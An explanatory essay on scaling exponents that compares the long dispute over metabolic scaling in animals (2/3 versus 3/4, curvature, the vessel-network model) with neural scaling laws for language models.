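# Explaining scaling exponents: what the dispute over metabolic scaling teaches about neural scaling laws

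## Power laws in animals and in neural networks

A scaling law describes how some property of a system changes with the system's size. The best-known example in animal physiology is Kleiber's law, named after the agricultural scientist Max Kleiber. It states that, across mammals and birds, the rate at which a resting animal uses energy rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its body mass. Similarly, in machine learning, the prediction error of a neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, falls roughly as a power of the network's size, of the amount of training data, and of the computation used in training.

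Researchers measured the scaling exponents for both animals and neural networks before theorists tried to derive them. Theorists have now proposed many derivations for animals, but biologists still disagree about the exponent's value. The derivations for networks are newer, and several compete.

### What a power law is

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^k. The number k is the scaling exponent and c is the prefactor. If x grows by a factor r, then y changes by the factor r^k, whatever value x had at the start. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

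log y = log c + k·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, then, a power law is a straight line of slope k, and the prefactor sets the line's height. Groups can share a slope and differ in height. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, describe such a case from 1960, when the physiologist Hemmingsen fitted lines of slope 3/4 to warm-blooded animals, cold-blooded animals and single-celled organisms, each line lower than the one before.

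For animals the slope is the metabolic exponent, b. If b = 3/4, we can compare a 30-gram mouse with a 3-kilogram cat. The cat has 100 times the mass, which is two steps of ten to the right on the logarithmic axis. Its metabolic rate is therefore one and a half steps higher, or about 32 times the mouse's (10^1.5 ≈ 32). The mouse uses about 5 kilocalories a day and the cat about 160. Gram for gram, the cat uses about a third as much energy as the mouse. With b = 1 the cat would need 100 times the mouse's energy, and with b = 2/3 only about 22 times.

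The local slope, the slope at a single point of a log-log plot, gives the percentage change in y for a one per cent change in x. It is constant only if the relation is a power law. Many other curves look straight over a narrow range, so a good linear fit there is weak evidence of a power law.

### From the surface law to three quarters

In animals, a theory came first. In 1838 the mathematician Sarrus and the physician Rameaux reasoned that a warm-blooded animal loses heat through its skin, so to keep its temperature constant it must produce heat in proportion to its surface area. For bodies of the same shape and density, surface area grows as the square of length and mass as the cube, so surface area is proportional to the 2/3 power of mass. The predicted metabolic exponent is therefore 2/3.

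The German physiologist Max Rubner supplied the evidence in 1883, with seven dogs weighing 3 to 31 kilograms. The smallest dog used about two and a half times as much energy per kilogram as the largest, but all seven used between 1,036 and 1,212 kilocalories a day per square metre of skin (Hulbert 2014, *A sceptics view*). This looked like strong support for the surface law, although the dogs ate during the experiment and lived at about 15 °C, so digestion and the cold may both have raised the figures.

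Comparisons between species needed stricter conditions, so physiologists settled on the basal metabolic rate, the power an adult, resting, fasting animal uses at a temperature where it needs no extra energy to warm or cool itself. In *Body Size and Metabolism*, Kleiber (1932) collected average basal rates for thirteen groups of animals, from ring doves of 150 grams to steers of 679 kilograms. The surface law predicts about the same heat output per square metre in every group, but it varied by 34 per cent around the mean. Kleiber did not count this scatter against the law, since random deviations average out as measurements accumulate. The more serious problem was that heat output per square metre tended to rise with body size, averaging 1,182 kilocalories in the six heavier groups and 670 in the six lighter ones.

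He then divided each group's heat output by various powers of body mass and looked for the power that left the least spread and the least remaining trend. The spread below is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Heat output divided by | Spread, all 13 groups | Spread, 9 groups without ruminants |
|---|---|---|
| body surface | 33.7% | 16.0% |
| mass^(2/3) | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| mass^0.70 | 14.3% | 9.1% |
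| mass^0.73 | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| mass^0.74 | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| mass^0.75 | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| mass^0.80 | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| mass | 80.2% | 61.9% |

The best exponent was 0.74, but only by a small margin over nearby values, and it drops to 0.73 without the steers, cows and sheep. Individual species also stray from the line. The steers weighed about 4,500 times as much as the ring doves and used about 424 times the energy, which gives a slope of 0.72 between those two points. Kleiber conceded that he could not tell from his data which power between 2/3 and 3/4 was right.

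The exponent was later rounded to 3/4, partly for convenience. The 3/4 power of a mass is easy to find on a slide rule by cubing the mass and taking the square root twice, which helped in working out feed and drug doses for farm animals. In a 1961 book, Kleiber saw little point in arguing over 0.734 against three quarters. Samuel Brody, who had found 0.73 in the same year as Kleiber's paper, rounded down and recommended 0.7 instead, as Hulbert notes. Later theories therefore set out to derive exactly a number that had been rounded. Larger surveys have since found a range of exponents, depending on the animals and the method.

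### Loss, parameters, data and compute

Neural scaling laws are much more recent than those for animals. The review *Neural networks* (2023) includes among the sources for these laws a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, and a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. The laws relate four quantities.

The loss measures how far a network's predictions are from the truth, and training lowers it. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The dataset size, D, is the number of tokens or examples the network trains on. Compute, C, is the number of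 arithmetic operations that training takes. For the usual kind of language model, C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more data.

Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can guess every next word. The error that remains however large the model and dataset is the irreducible loss, E. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the widely used formula that includes it, which in the notation used here is

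L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D,

where A and B are prefactors and the two loss exponents, α_N and α_D, tell how fast the loss falls with parameters and with data.

If one of the two reducible terms dominates, halving it requires N or D to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). With α = 0.5, the rate at which random sampling error shrinks with sample size, the factor is 4. With α = 0.076, the value that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters, it is about 9,000. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10. Halving the term takes 1,024 times the resources at the upper end of that range and about a million times at the lower end. Small differences in the exponent therefore make a large difference to the cost of improving a model.

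The floor makes these slopes harder to interpret. If the loss is a power law plus a constant floor, the local slope equals α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With a true exponent of 1/3 and a floor that makes up 80 per cent of the loss, the local slope is only 0.07. Succi and colleagues show that even a small floor can have this effect. With an exponent of 1/3 and a floor at one per cent of the starting loss, the floor equals the reducible part once N has grown about a millionfold, and the apparent exponent keeps falling after that. It is disputed how much a neglected floor contributes to the small published exponents, but Succi and colleagues also argue that this makes little practical difference, because the loss falls just as slowly either way.

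### Why a fitted line is not enough

Kleiber had a practical reason for wanting a theory. He wrote that even if the relation served only to compare animals and estimate their food needs, a weakness in its theory might mean that people were applying it wrongly. For example, over a 10,000-fold range of body mass, exponents of 2/3 and 3/4 give predictions that differ by a factor of about 2.2, which would be a large error in a drug dose.

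Physicists who later took up the subject wanted to explain the exponents as well as fit them. West and Brown (2004), in *Life's Universal Scaling Laws*, point out that many other traits also seem to scale as multiples of the 1/4 power of mass. In mammals, life span rises roughly as the 1/4 power of mass and heart rate falls as the same power, so the number of heartbeats in a lifetime is about constant, near 1.5 billion. Fitting a separate line to each trait leaves that pattern unexplained, whereas a theory that derived the exponents from the body's construction would connect them and would also predict quantities nobody has measured yet. Hulbert doubts that there is a single explanation. He sees scaling as a way of describing proportions and thinks the word "law" has misled people into looking for one physical principle behind varied data.

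Explaining the exponent matters for neural networks because developers have used the fitted curves to justify ever larger spending on data, hardware and electricity, and each new model lies beyond the range of the data points used for the fit. The fit alone gives no reason to expect the trend to continue there. Nor can a developer learn from it whether the exponent depends on the data, in which case a different network would not help much, or on the network and its training. There is some evidence that the exponent can change. According to *Neural networks*, researchers have beaten power-law scaling by pruning the training set with a good measure of which examples are worth keeping.

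Theory was slow to catch up for neural networks too. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) state in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text.

### How far the comparison goes

Published comparisons of the two fields are short. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the rules for dividing a compute budget "forms of allometric scaling", using the biologists' term for the way traits change in proportion to body size. They note that evolution produced different relations between brain mass and body mass in hominids, other primates and other mammals, and suggest that the best balance between parameters and data similarly shifts as hardware, data and uses change. An influential estimate of that balance was about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their comparison is between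 these two proportions and does not address the metabolic exponent or the loss exponent.

*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) applies the reasoning in the other direction, from neural networks to animals. It starts from the finding that training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters. This follows from C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, if data grows in proportion to parameters. A brain twice the size would then need about four times the training, which may be one reason human brains did not keep growing. The paper acknowledges that metabolic demands may have set the limit instead, and the hypothesis is untested. A full comparison of the derivations in the two fields does not seem to exist. Anyone attempting one would have to work from two separate literatures and take some care, because animals and networks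 differ in ways that affect what counts as evidence.

A neural scaling law plots the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. Natural selection has no such fixed target, and metabolic rate is at most one of many things that affect survival and reproduction. A theory that assumes evolution has minimised some quantity, as the best-known account of the 3/4 exponent does, therefore needs to justify its choice of quantity. A network's objective needs no such justification because it is written in the training code, although training may not reach the best possible value.

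Metabolic rate rises with body mass, and in Kleiber's data it spans a factor of more than 400. Loss instead falls towards a floor that nobody can observe directly. Succi and colleagues note that in most language-model work, loss drops by only a factor of about three while N grows by several powers of ten. Over so small a range of loss, a power law is hard to tell apart from a gently bending curve, and the estimated exponent depends on the estimated floor.

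Researchers can also retrain networks. They can train one design on datasets of ten sizes, or keep the size and replace the text, and see whether the slope changes. An intervention like this, changing one factor while holding the others fixed, is the most direct way to test a proposed cause. Biologists mostly cannot do this with animals. Kleiber worried that 24 hours without food is a different condition for a steer than for a hen, and that his hens had low values because they were measured in the dark.

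Researchers can intervene on animals within limits. In 1888 the physiologist Hoesslin kept one dog in a warm room at 32 °C while its littermate brother grew up at 5 °C. If heat loss alone fixed the metabolic rate, and the dogs' insulation stayed the same, the cold dog should have used several times as much energy as its brother. It used only 12 per cent more. After 88 days its coat weighed 129 grams, against 36 for the warm dog. Experimenters can set temperature, but body mass is much harder to control, since no one can make a mouse as heavy as a steer and leave the rest of it unchanged. Network size is easy to set by comparison, but repeating the largest training runs many times is too expensive, so most controlled experiments use smaller networks and assume the trend continues.

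## What exponent do animals follow?

Kleiber's thirteen groups of animals gave an exponent close to 3/4 and clearly above 2/3. By the early 2000s physiologists had measured basal metabolic rates in more than 600 species of mammals, and they still disagreed about whether the exponent was 2/3 or 3/4. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, attributes such long-running disputes mainly to differences in statistical method and in what researchers take a law to mean, and only secondarily to new findings. Much of the argument about mammals fits this explanation.

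Researchers usually estimate b by collecting an average body mass and basal metabolic rate for each species, taking the logarithm of both, and finding the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is the estimate. In *Mammalian metabolic allometry*, Sieg and colleagues (2009) listed three decisions that come before the fit and were still unsettled: which measurements meet the definition of basal, which kind of regression to use, and whether to correct for the relatedness of species. Each decision can move the slope by a few hundredths, which matters because 2/3 and 3/4 differ by only 0.083.

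### The case for two thirds

*Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, 2001) took 2/3 as the default, because it follows from simple geometry, and tested whether the data were strong enough to reject it. The paper re-analysed older data sets for mammals and birds, including Kleiber's, and found little reason to prefer 3/4. In mammals, though, the exponent seemed to be higher among the larger species. Ilker and colleagues found a similar result in a much larger modern data set, where the exponent is 0.66 for mammals under 10 kilograms and 0.73 for all mammals together.

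White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, compiled data on 619 species from 19 orders. They accounted for digestive state, body temperature and shared ancestry, and found no support for an exponent of 3/4.

An animal that is still digesting is not at its basal rate. Food takes about 12 hours on average to pass through a 20-gram plant-eater and nearly three days to pass through a 500-kilogram one. Ruminants may need a week without food to reach a fasting state, but experimenters seldom wait longer than 72 hours. The published rates for the heaviest plant-eaters are therefore probably too high, and because these animals are at the far right of the plot, they make the fitted line steeper. Hoofed mammals and elephants are about 5 per cent of mammal species, but they made up between 28 and 39 per cent of the data in the classic compilations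 of the 1930s and 1940s. Without them, and without kangaroos, rabbits and shrews, whose measurements are doubtful for similar reasons, the exponent is 0.686.

Correcting for body temperature lowers the exponent again. Chemical reactions run faster in a warmer body, and larger mammals tend to be slightly warmer, so part of the rise in metabolic rate with mass in a plain fit may be due to temperature. If every species' rate is converted to the value expected at 36.2 °C, the exponent falls to 0.675, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.662 to 0.688, which includes 2/3 and excludes 3/4. Before the correction, the interval was 0.672 to 0.700, which excludes 3/4 and narrowly excludes 2/3. The case for exactly 2/3 therefore depends on the correction, which is open to question because the definition of basal rate does not mention body temperature and a warmer body may be partly a result of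 a faster metabolism.

### The case for three quarters

Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004), in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*, combined the existing compilations and corrected errors in them. They found misplaced decimal points, shifted rows and some values that differed tenfold between data sets, even though they were for the same species and came from the same original study. The cleaned data covered 626 species. A straight line fitted to all of them had a slope of 0.712, with an interval of 0.699 to 0.724, which excludes both 2/3 and 3/4.

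But they did not trust that line. Physiologists had measured these animals for many different purposes, and 477 of the 626 species weighed less than a kilogram. Many were rodents. A least-squares fit therefore mostly described small mammals. To correct for this, Savage and colleagues divided the logarithmic mass axis into equal steps of 0.1, averaged the species within each step, and fitted a line to the 52 averages. The slope rose to 0.737, and its interval, 0.711 to 0.762, included 3/4 and excluded 2/3.

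Binning gives every size class equal weight, which is reasonable if the question is about the whole range of mammals. But a bin of many mouse-sized species then has the same weight as the bin that holds a single elephant, so large animals get the most weight per species. These include the animals that are hardest to measure in a fasting state.

Savage and colleagues also doubted that research should focus so much on basal rate, which is hard to measure and requires an animal to rest and fast, so that it is not in a steady state. They looked at field metabolic rate, the average power an animal uses while living free, and again the interval for the exponent included 3/4 and excluded 2/3. The maximum rate during exercise rose more steeply with body mass than either the basal or the field rate. In other measurements, the exponent is about 0.75 for the peak after a meal, 0.87 for hard exercise,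 and 0.65 for the maximum an animal reaches in the cold, so there is no reason to expect a single exponent for metabolic rate across different activities and conditions.

### Logarithms and relatives

Taking logarithms before fitting is a choice. The table gives the exponents obtained from Savage and colleagues' binned data by fitting a straight line to the logarithms and by fitting a power curve directly to the values in watts and grams.

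| Data used | Line through logarithms | Curve through raw values |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 bins | 0.737 | 0.909 |
| Without the elephant | 0.728 | 0.686 |
| Bins under 260 g | 0.678 | 0.656 |
| Bins over 260 g, without the elephant | 0.797 | 0.686 |

The difference arises because the two methods weight errors differently. Suppose a fit predicts 10 watts for one species and 100 for another, and both actually use about 26 per cent more. On the logarithmic scale the two errors are equal. In watts they are 2.6 and 26, and because least squares uses squared errors, the larger animal's error counts a hundred times as much. The elephant, nearly ten times as heavy as the next heaviest species, therefore determines the raw fit almost alone. Removing it changes the exponent by more than 0.2 in the raw fit and by 0.009 in the logarithmic fit.

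Critics of the logarithmic method answer that it gives small animals too much influence and that the resulting line badly underestimates the metabolic rates of the largest ones. The mathematician Niall MacKay (2012) defends the method in *Of Bombs and Boats and Mice and Men* by imagining a mouse with ten times the metabolic rate expected for its size and a bear with a rate 10 per cent above expectation. Anyone who believes in a scaling relation would call the mouse the stranger animal. The logarithmic scale agrees, placing the mouse about 24 times further from the line than the bear, whereas the bear looks stranger in watts. This argument seems right to me when the aim is to estimate a scaling exponent, which concerns ratios, but the critics have a point about the largest animals.

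The last two rows of the table show why. In fits to the logarithms, the exponent is 0.678 for small mammals and 0.797 for large ones, so a single straight line cannot fit both.

Least squares also treats each species as independent evidence, but two species of mouse resemble each other partly because they inherited the same physiology. In *Phylogeny and metabolic scaling in mammals*, Capellini, Venditti and Barton used a method that estimates how strongly relatives resemble one another and discounts the data accordingly. They found that the exponent was 3/4 in some lineages, 2/3 in others, and significantly different from both in still others. Of two common shortcuts they checked, ignoring ancestry gave wrong slopes in 30 per cent of cases, and assuming that resemblance closely follows the family tree did so in 50 per cent.

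### A curve instead of a line

If the slope is low among small mammals and high among large ones, the relation may not be a power law at all. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, had already reported a slope that increases with mass, in collections of 391 and 619 species. The fullest treatment came five years later, when Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, added one term to the usual equation:

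log R = β₀ + β₁·log M + β₂·(log M)²

R is the basal metabolic rate in watts, M is the mass in grams, and the logarithms are base 10. If β₂ is zero, the equation is an ordinary power law with exponent β₁. If β₂ is positive, the line on the log-log plot bends upwards.

Kolokotrones and colleagues fitted the quadratic to 636 species of mammals, leaving out the orca in case its size gave it too much influence. The estimate of β₂ was 0.0322, about six times its standard error, with a P value of 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the true relation were straight and the species were independent, a bend at least this strong would turn up by chance about once in a billion samples. Yet the extra term raised the variation explained only from 95.8 to 96.1 per cent. With 636 species even a slight bend is easy to detect, but mass explains so much of the variation that little remains for any other term. The bend matters most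 at the ends of the range. For an elephant of 3.7 tonnes, the quadratic predicts about 2,700 watts, while the straight line fitted to the binned data without the elephant predicts about 1,100. Kolokotrones and colleagues report that their curve predicts both the elephant and the orca well, although neither was in the fit.

For 447 of the species they also found body temperatures, and they added a term for the effect of temperature on reaction rates. In this version β₁ is 0.5371 and β₂ is 0.0294. Differentiating with respect to log M gives, at a fixed body temperature,

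local slope = 0.5371 + 0.0588·log M.

The slope rises with body mass, from 0.57 to 0.87 over the range of the data. It is about 0.60 at 10 grams (where log M is 1), 0.71 at 1 kilogram, and 0.83 at 100 kilograms. It passes through 2/3 at about 160 grams and 3/4 at about 4.2 kilograms.

A straight line forced through such a curve has a slope that depends on which animals are in the sample. Algebra gives the expected value as

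β₁ + β₂·(2m + s/v),

where m is the average of log M in the sample, v is its variance, and s is its third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the distribution is symmetrical, s is zero and the line's slope equals the curve's local slope at the average log mass. A sample centred on 160 grams would then give 2/3, and one centred on 4.2 kilograms would give 3/4, with no difference in the biology and no mistake in the arithmetic.

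Kolokotrones and colleagues tested this on eight earlier data sets and predicted the published exponents from the distribution of masses alone. The effect of mass also explains why the two rival analyses got different exponents. Leaving out large plant-eaters lowers the average mass and therefore the exponent. Grouping the data into equal bins raises the average mass, and doing so increased the exponent from 0.712 to 0.737.

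Incomplete fasting in large herbivores could produce some of the same bend, because it raises the right-hand end of the plot. But the quadratic term remained significant when Kolokotrones and colleagues controlled for food type, habitat, climate and shared ancestry, so this kind of measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole bend. The best-known derivation of 3/4 also predicts a bend for animals of finite size, but in the opposite direction. If the curve is extended beyond the data, its slope reaches 1 at around 100 tonnes, roughly the mass of a blue whale. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggest that this might limit how large animals can grow, but the extrapolation is less certain because they have data on few large species.

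### MacKay's objection

MacKay objected to the quadratic in a journal comment in 2011 and again in the 2012 essay. MacKay points out that one can't take the logarithm of a mass, only of the ratio between a mass and some unit. The choice of unit doesn't affect the exponent of a power law, but it does change β₁ in the quadratic. Switching from grams to kilograms changes β₁ from 0.5371 to 0.7135, and with a unit of a little under a billionth of a gram, β₁ is zero. MacKay accepts that β₂ is the same in every unit, but argues that being able to fit a quadratic means nothing by itself, because a short stretch of a parabola far from its turning point looks just like a straight line.

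Three of the four researchers replied in *Curvature in metabolic scaling: A reply to MacKay* (Deeds, Savage and Fontana, 2011). They said they had used the quadratic to detect and describe a bend, not as a physical law. Only β₂ matters for that purpose, and it doesn't depend on the unit of mass. They also rejected MacKay's alternative, which was to fit a straight line and then fit a quadratic, centred on the average log mass, to the residuals. Fitting in two steps can never describe the data better than fitting in one. The two methods agree if the log masses are symmetrical about their average, but the data contain far more small mammals than large ones.

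The reply makes a convincing case that the bend exists. A parabola can fit points scattered around a straight line, but the fitted β₂ would rarely be six standard errors from zero. MacKay's point about units still means that β₁ is not "the" exponent. It is only the local slope at one unit of mass, and if the unit is a gram, that is less than any mammal weighs. The essay also reports that marsupials lie very close to a straight line with an exponent of 0.75 ± 0.01, and that the visible bend is among placental mammals. The bend may not be general to mammals, although marsupials cover a narrower range of sizes, which makes a bend harder to see.

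### Other animals, and animals within a species

The exponents vary more widely outside the mammals. Ilker and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each large group of organisms and calculated the share of the variation in metabolic rate per gram that each fit explained.

| Group | Exponent | Share of variation in rate per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.73 | 79% |
| Birds | 0.66 | 84% |
| Cold-blooded animals | 0.80 | 42% |
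| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 0.86 | 15% |
| Bacteria and archaea | 1.11 | 3% |

The first two figures are not new. Brody and Procter found 0.64 for birds and 0.73 for mammals in 1932, before Kleiber popularised a single exponent for both. The fits for single-celled organisms explain so little of the variation that their exponents mean hardly anything. When all organisms are plotted together, across 22 orders of magnitude in mass, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass. About 86 per cent of organisms lie within a factor of ten of the average, 0.004 watts per gram. The slope can be below 1 within groups and near 1 overall because groups of larger organisms tend to sit on higher lines.

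Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, reports exponents from about 0.1 to 1.6, most of them between 0.5 and 1. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing individuals of different sizes within one species. Exponents measured this way average 0.67 for reptiles and for snails and their relatives, 0.83 for insects, 0.88 for spiders and 0.95 for open-water invertebrates. Living conditions can also shift the exponent. Small crustaceans called amphipods have lower exponents in springs where fish hunt them than in springs without fish.

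Defenders of 3/4 reply that a single species usually covers too small a range of sizes for a reliable slope, and that the exponents approach 3/4 as the range widens. Glazier checked this with 642 relationships from 218 animal species. Half of them differed significantly from 0.75, as did 73 per cent of those covering at least a hundredfold range of mass and 89 per cent of those covering a range of about 300-fold or more. This is good evidence against a universal 3/4, but weaker than it looks, because better data make any exact value easier to reject, even one that is nearly right. The same caution applies to Glazier's count of publications between 1900 and 2019, in which 358 studies documented significant variation and 22 supported a uniform 3/4, because the count does not measure how large the variation is.

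Ilker and colleagues describe two contrasting cases. The flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* grows when it eats and shrinks when it starves, so experimenters can vary its size widely within one species. Across a thousandfold range of mass, its exponent is very close to 3/4 because larger worms store more reserves per cell, which makes each cell heavier while its power use stays about the same. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, grows about ten-thousandfold through five stages separated by moults. Each stage seems to have its own slope and starting level, and biologists still argue over whether these are five separate relations or one with an exponent of about 0.9.

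### Whether there is anything to explain

Some biologists have concluded that the search for a derivation rests on a mistake. The Polish biologist Jan Kozłowski said, "I don't believe there's anything to explain—there's no universal scaling exponent" (Whitfield 2004, *Ecology's Big, Hot Idea*). He was more impressed by the variation among animals of the same mass, whose metabolic rates can differ more than tenfold. In *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (2020), he and his colleagues still called the quest for a unifying explanation futile, citing as an example the series of papers on mammals that had argued in turn for 2/3, for 3/4 and for neither.

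James Brown, one of the ecologists behind the blood-vessel theory, answered Kozłowski in Whitfield's article. He said that quarter powers keep appearing in traits as different as life histories and rates of evolution, and that without a baseline prediction nobody can tell which animals are exceptional. The second point is fair, but a fitted line also provides a baseline, without any theory of where the line comes from.

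The evidence against a universal exponent is strong, even within mammals, but Kozłowski's other claim, that nothing needs explaining, does not follow from it. Mammals and birds use less energy per gram as they get larger. This pattern holds across hundreds of species, and body size accounts for about four fifths of the variation in their rates per gram. Even if no animal follows an exact 3/4 law, it remains unclear why the slope in these groups is well below 1 and why it steepens among larger mammals.

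## Deriving the three-quarters exponent from blood vessels

The best-known explanation of why large mammals use less energy per gram than small ones comes from West, Brown and Enquist (1997), a physicist and two ecologists. In *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology*, they argued that the blood vessels govern how fast oxygen reaches an animal's tissues, and that a network which wastes as little of the heart's work as possible makes metabolic rate rise as the 3/4 power of body mass.

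Blood makes up roughly the same share of a mammal's mass whatever its size. In a bigger body the blood has further to travel, so a larger share of it fills the long, wide vessels leading out from the heart. That leaves a smaller share for the capillaries, the finest vessels, where oxygen passes into the tissue. A heavier animal therefore has fewer capillaries per gram and, if every capillary delivers oxygen at the same rate, a lower metabolic rate per gram. The vessel-network model derives an exponent from this argument.

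### Eight assumptions

The 1997 paper is five pages long and leaves some of its assumptions implicit. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) lists all the assumptions and repeats the derivation step by step.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. The supply network largely determines how metabolic rate scales with mass | Makes the vessels the place to look for the exponent |
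| 2. The vessels form a hierarchy, from the aorta down to the capillaries | Gives levels that we can number |
| 3. All vessels at one level are alike | Gives each level one length and one radius |
| 4. Every vessel splits into the same number of smaller ones, n | Gives the number of vessels at each level |
| 5. The network fills the body | Sets how fast the vessels get shorter |
| 6. Evolution has minimised the energy lost in pumping blood | Sets how fast the vessels get narrower, and makes blood volume proportional to body mass |
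| 7. Capillaries are the same in every species | Lets us compare animals of different sizes |
| 8. Oxygen leaves the blood only in the capillaries | Makes metabolic rate proportional to the number of capillaries |

Assumptions 2 to 4 describe an averaged network. In a real body, for example, the route from the heart to a capillary in the heart's own muscle branches fewer times than the route to a capillary in the foot. The 1997 paper presents the constant branching number as a result of minimising energy loss, but Savage and colleagues point out that the calculation has too few constraints to determine it, so it must be assumed separately.

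### From vessels to an exponent

Suppose there are K branchings between the aorta and the capillaries. The number of capillaries, N_cap, is then n^K.

We start with the vessels' lengths. Each capillary serves a small territory of tissue, and together the capillaries serve the whole body. The vessels one level up serve the same tissue, but there are 1/n as many of them, so each has a territory n times as large. If a territory's volume grows as the cube of the vessel's length, each vessel is n^(1/3) times as long as the vessels it splits into, or about 1.26 times as long when n is 2.

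Similarly, each vessel's radius is n^(1/a) times that of its daughters, where the number a depends on the physics of the flow. If a = 2, the daughters together have the same cross-section as their parent, and the blood keeps its speed. If a = 3, the total cross-section grows by a factor of n^(1/3) at every branching, and the blood slows down.

Now we can add up the blood. A vessel's volume is its cross-section times its length. One level closer to the heart, the vessels are n times fewer, n^(1/3) times longer and n^(2/a) times larger in cross-section, so that level holds

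q = n^(1/3 + 2/a − 1)

times as much blood as the level below it. If v is the volume of one capillary, the total blood volume is

V = N_cap·v·(1 + q + q² + … + q^K).

When q is greater than 1 and K is large, the terms nearest the heart dominate, and the sum is roughly proportional to q^K. Since n^K is N_cap, this gives

V ∝ N_cap^(1/3 + 2/a).

Metabolic rate, R, is proportional to N_cap (assumptions 7 and 8), and body mass is proportional to V (assumption 6). The metabolic exponent is therefore

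b = 1/(1/3 + 2/a) = 3a/(a + 6).

With a = 2, blood volume grows as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries, so b = 3/4. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another has only 1,000 times as many capillaries, so each capillary serves ten times as much tissue. With a = 3, q equals 1 and every level holds the same amount of blood. The sum is then K + 1, which grows as the logarithm of the number of capillaries, so b equals 1, apart from a slowly changing correction.

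### The assumption that produces 3/4

The branching number n has dropped out of the exponent, so the exponent is the same whether vessels split into two or three. It does depend on the value of a, which comes from assumption 6.

A network can waste the heart's work through friction or reflection. Friction between blood and vessel walls matters most in narrow vessels. For a given volume of blood, it is lowest when a = 3, a result published in 1926 and known as Murray's law. Reflection can occur because the heart pumps in pulses, and part of a pulse can bounce back where a vessel divides. There is no reflection if the daughter vessels together have the same impedance, or opposition to the pulse, as their parent. Matching the impedances requires a = 2 in wide vessels and a = 3 in narrow ones.

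The 1997 model uses a = 2 near the heart and a = 3 near the capillaries. In the model, the value changes a fixed number of levels above the capillaries, because the change depends on vessel radius and capillaries have the same radius in every species. A larger animal therefore has more levels with a = 2 but the same number with a = 3. In a large enough animal, the a = 2 vessels hold nearly all the blood, and the exponent approaches 3/4.

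Minimising friction alone would give an exponent of 1, and the reduction to 3/4 comes from matching the pulse in the large arteries. The result also depends on the length rule. If each vessel were n^(1/2) times as long as its daughters, as in a flat, two-dimensional body, a = 2 would give b = 2/3. Savage and colleagues note that the length rule becomes less realistic close to the heart. The vessels there dominate the sum, so errors in the rule there affect the exponent most.

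### Animals of finite size

The approximation that gave 3/4 keeps only the largest term. Each narrow level holds the same volume, N_cap·v, so the narrow levels together add a term proportional to R. The wide levels add a term that grows as R^(4/3). Apart from a small adjustment to the first coefficient, body mass is therefore

M = c0·R + c1·R^(4/3),

where c0 and c1 are both positive. R grows as M^(3/4) only when the second term dwarfs the first, which happens exactly only in an infinitely large animal.

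For real mammals the first term is not small. West and colleagues calculated that if every vessel splits in two, 24 levels are of the narrow kind, which pushes the exponent towards 1. They put the total at about 25 levels in a shrew and about 34 in a human. With these figures, the sum gives a local slope of about 0.93 for the shrew and 0.81 for the human. The slope is still slightly above 0.75 in an animal 100 million times heavier than the shrew.

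Savage and colleagues calculated the exponent a physiologist would measure if the model were exactly right. They simulated sets of animals with blood volumes spanning eight powers of ten, about the range from a shrew to a whale. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms, as researchers do with real species, and got a slope of 0.81 whether vessels split into two or into three. This is outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the published mammal exponents they compared it with.

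They then tried to bring the figure down by making the model more realistic:

- Spreading the change from wide to narrow vessels over 12 or 24 levels, instead of a single one, made little difference and raised the exponent slightly.
- Letting vessels split into two near the heart and into three, four or five near the capillaries lowered it, but never as far as 3/4.
- Sampling many small animals and few large ones, as the real data do, had almost no effect.

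The number 24 is uncertain. The calculation depends strongly on the length and radius of a capillary, and published values for both differ by as much as a factor of two. It also assumes that in a shrew the pulse disappears as soon as blood leaves the aorta, which is unlikely. If fewer levels were of the narrow kind, the predicted exponent would be closer to 3/4. But anatomists would have to measure that smaller number independently, since otherwise it would be chosen to suit the answer.

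Savage and colleagues also noticed that 0.81 is closer to the exponents for mammals exercising at their limit, which one survey put at 0.88, so the model might describe an animal at full effort better than one at rest. They were cautious about this because a network built for peak effort would presumably maximise delivery, whereas assumption 6 is that the network minimises the energy used to pump blood.

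The corrected model also predicts that heart and breathing rates fall as roughly the −0.27 power of body mass, whether the sample contains small animals or large ones. The measured exponent for heart rate is −0.33 over the smallest three powers of ten in mass and −0.25 over six. For breathing rate it is −0.64 over the smallest two powers of ten and −0.26 over seven. The data sets are small, with 26 points for heart rate and 22 for breathing rate. Both exponents approach −1/4 as the range widens, but they start much further from it than the model predicts.

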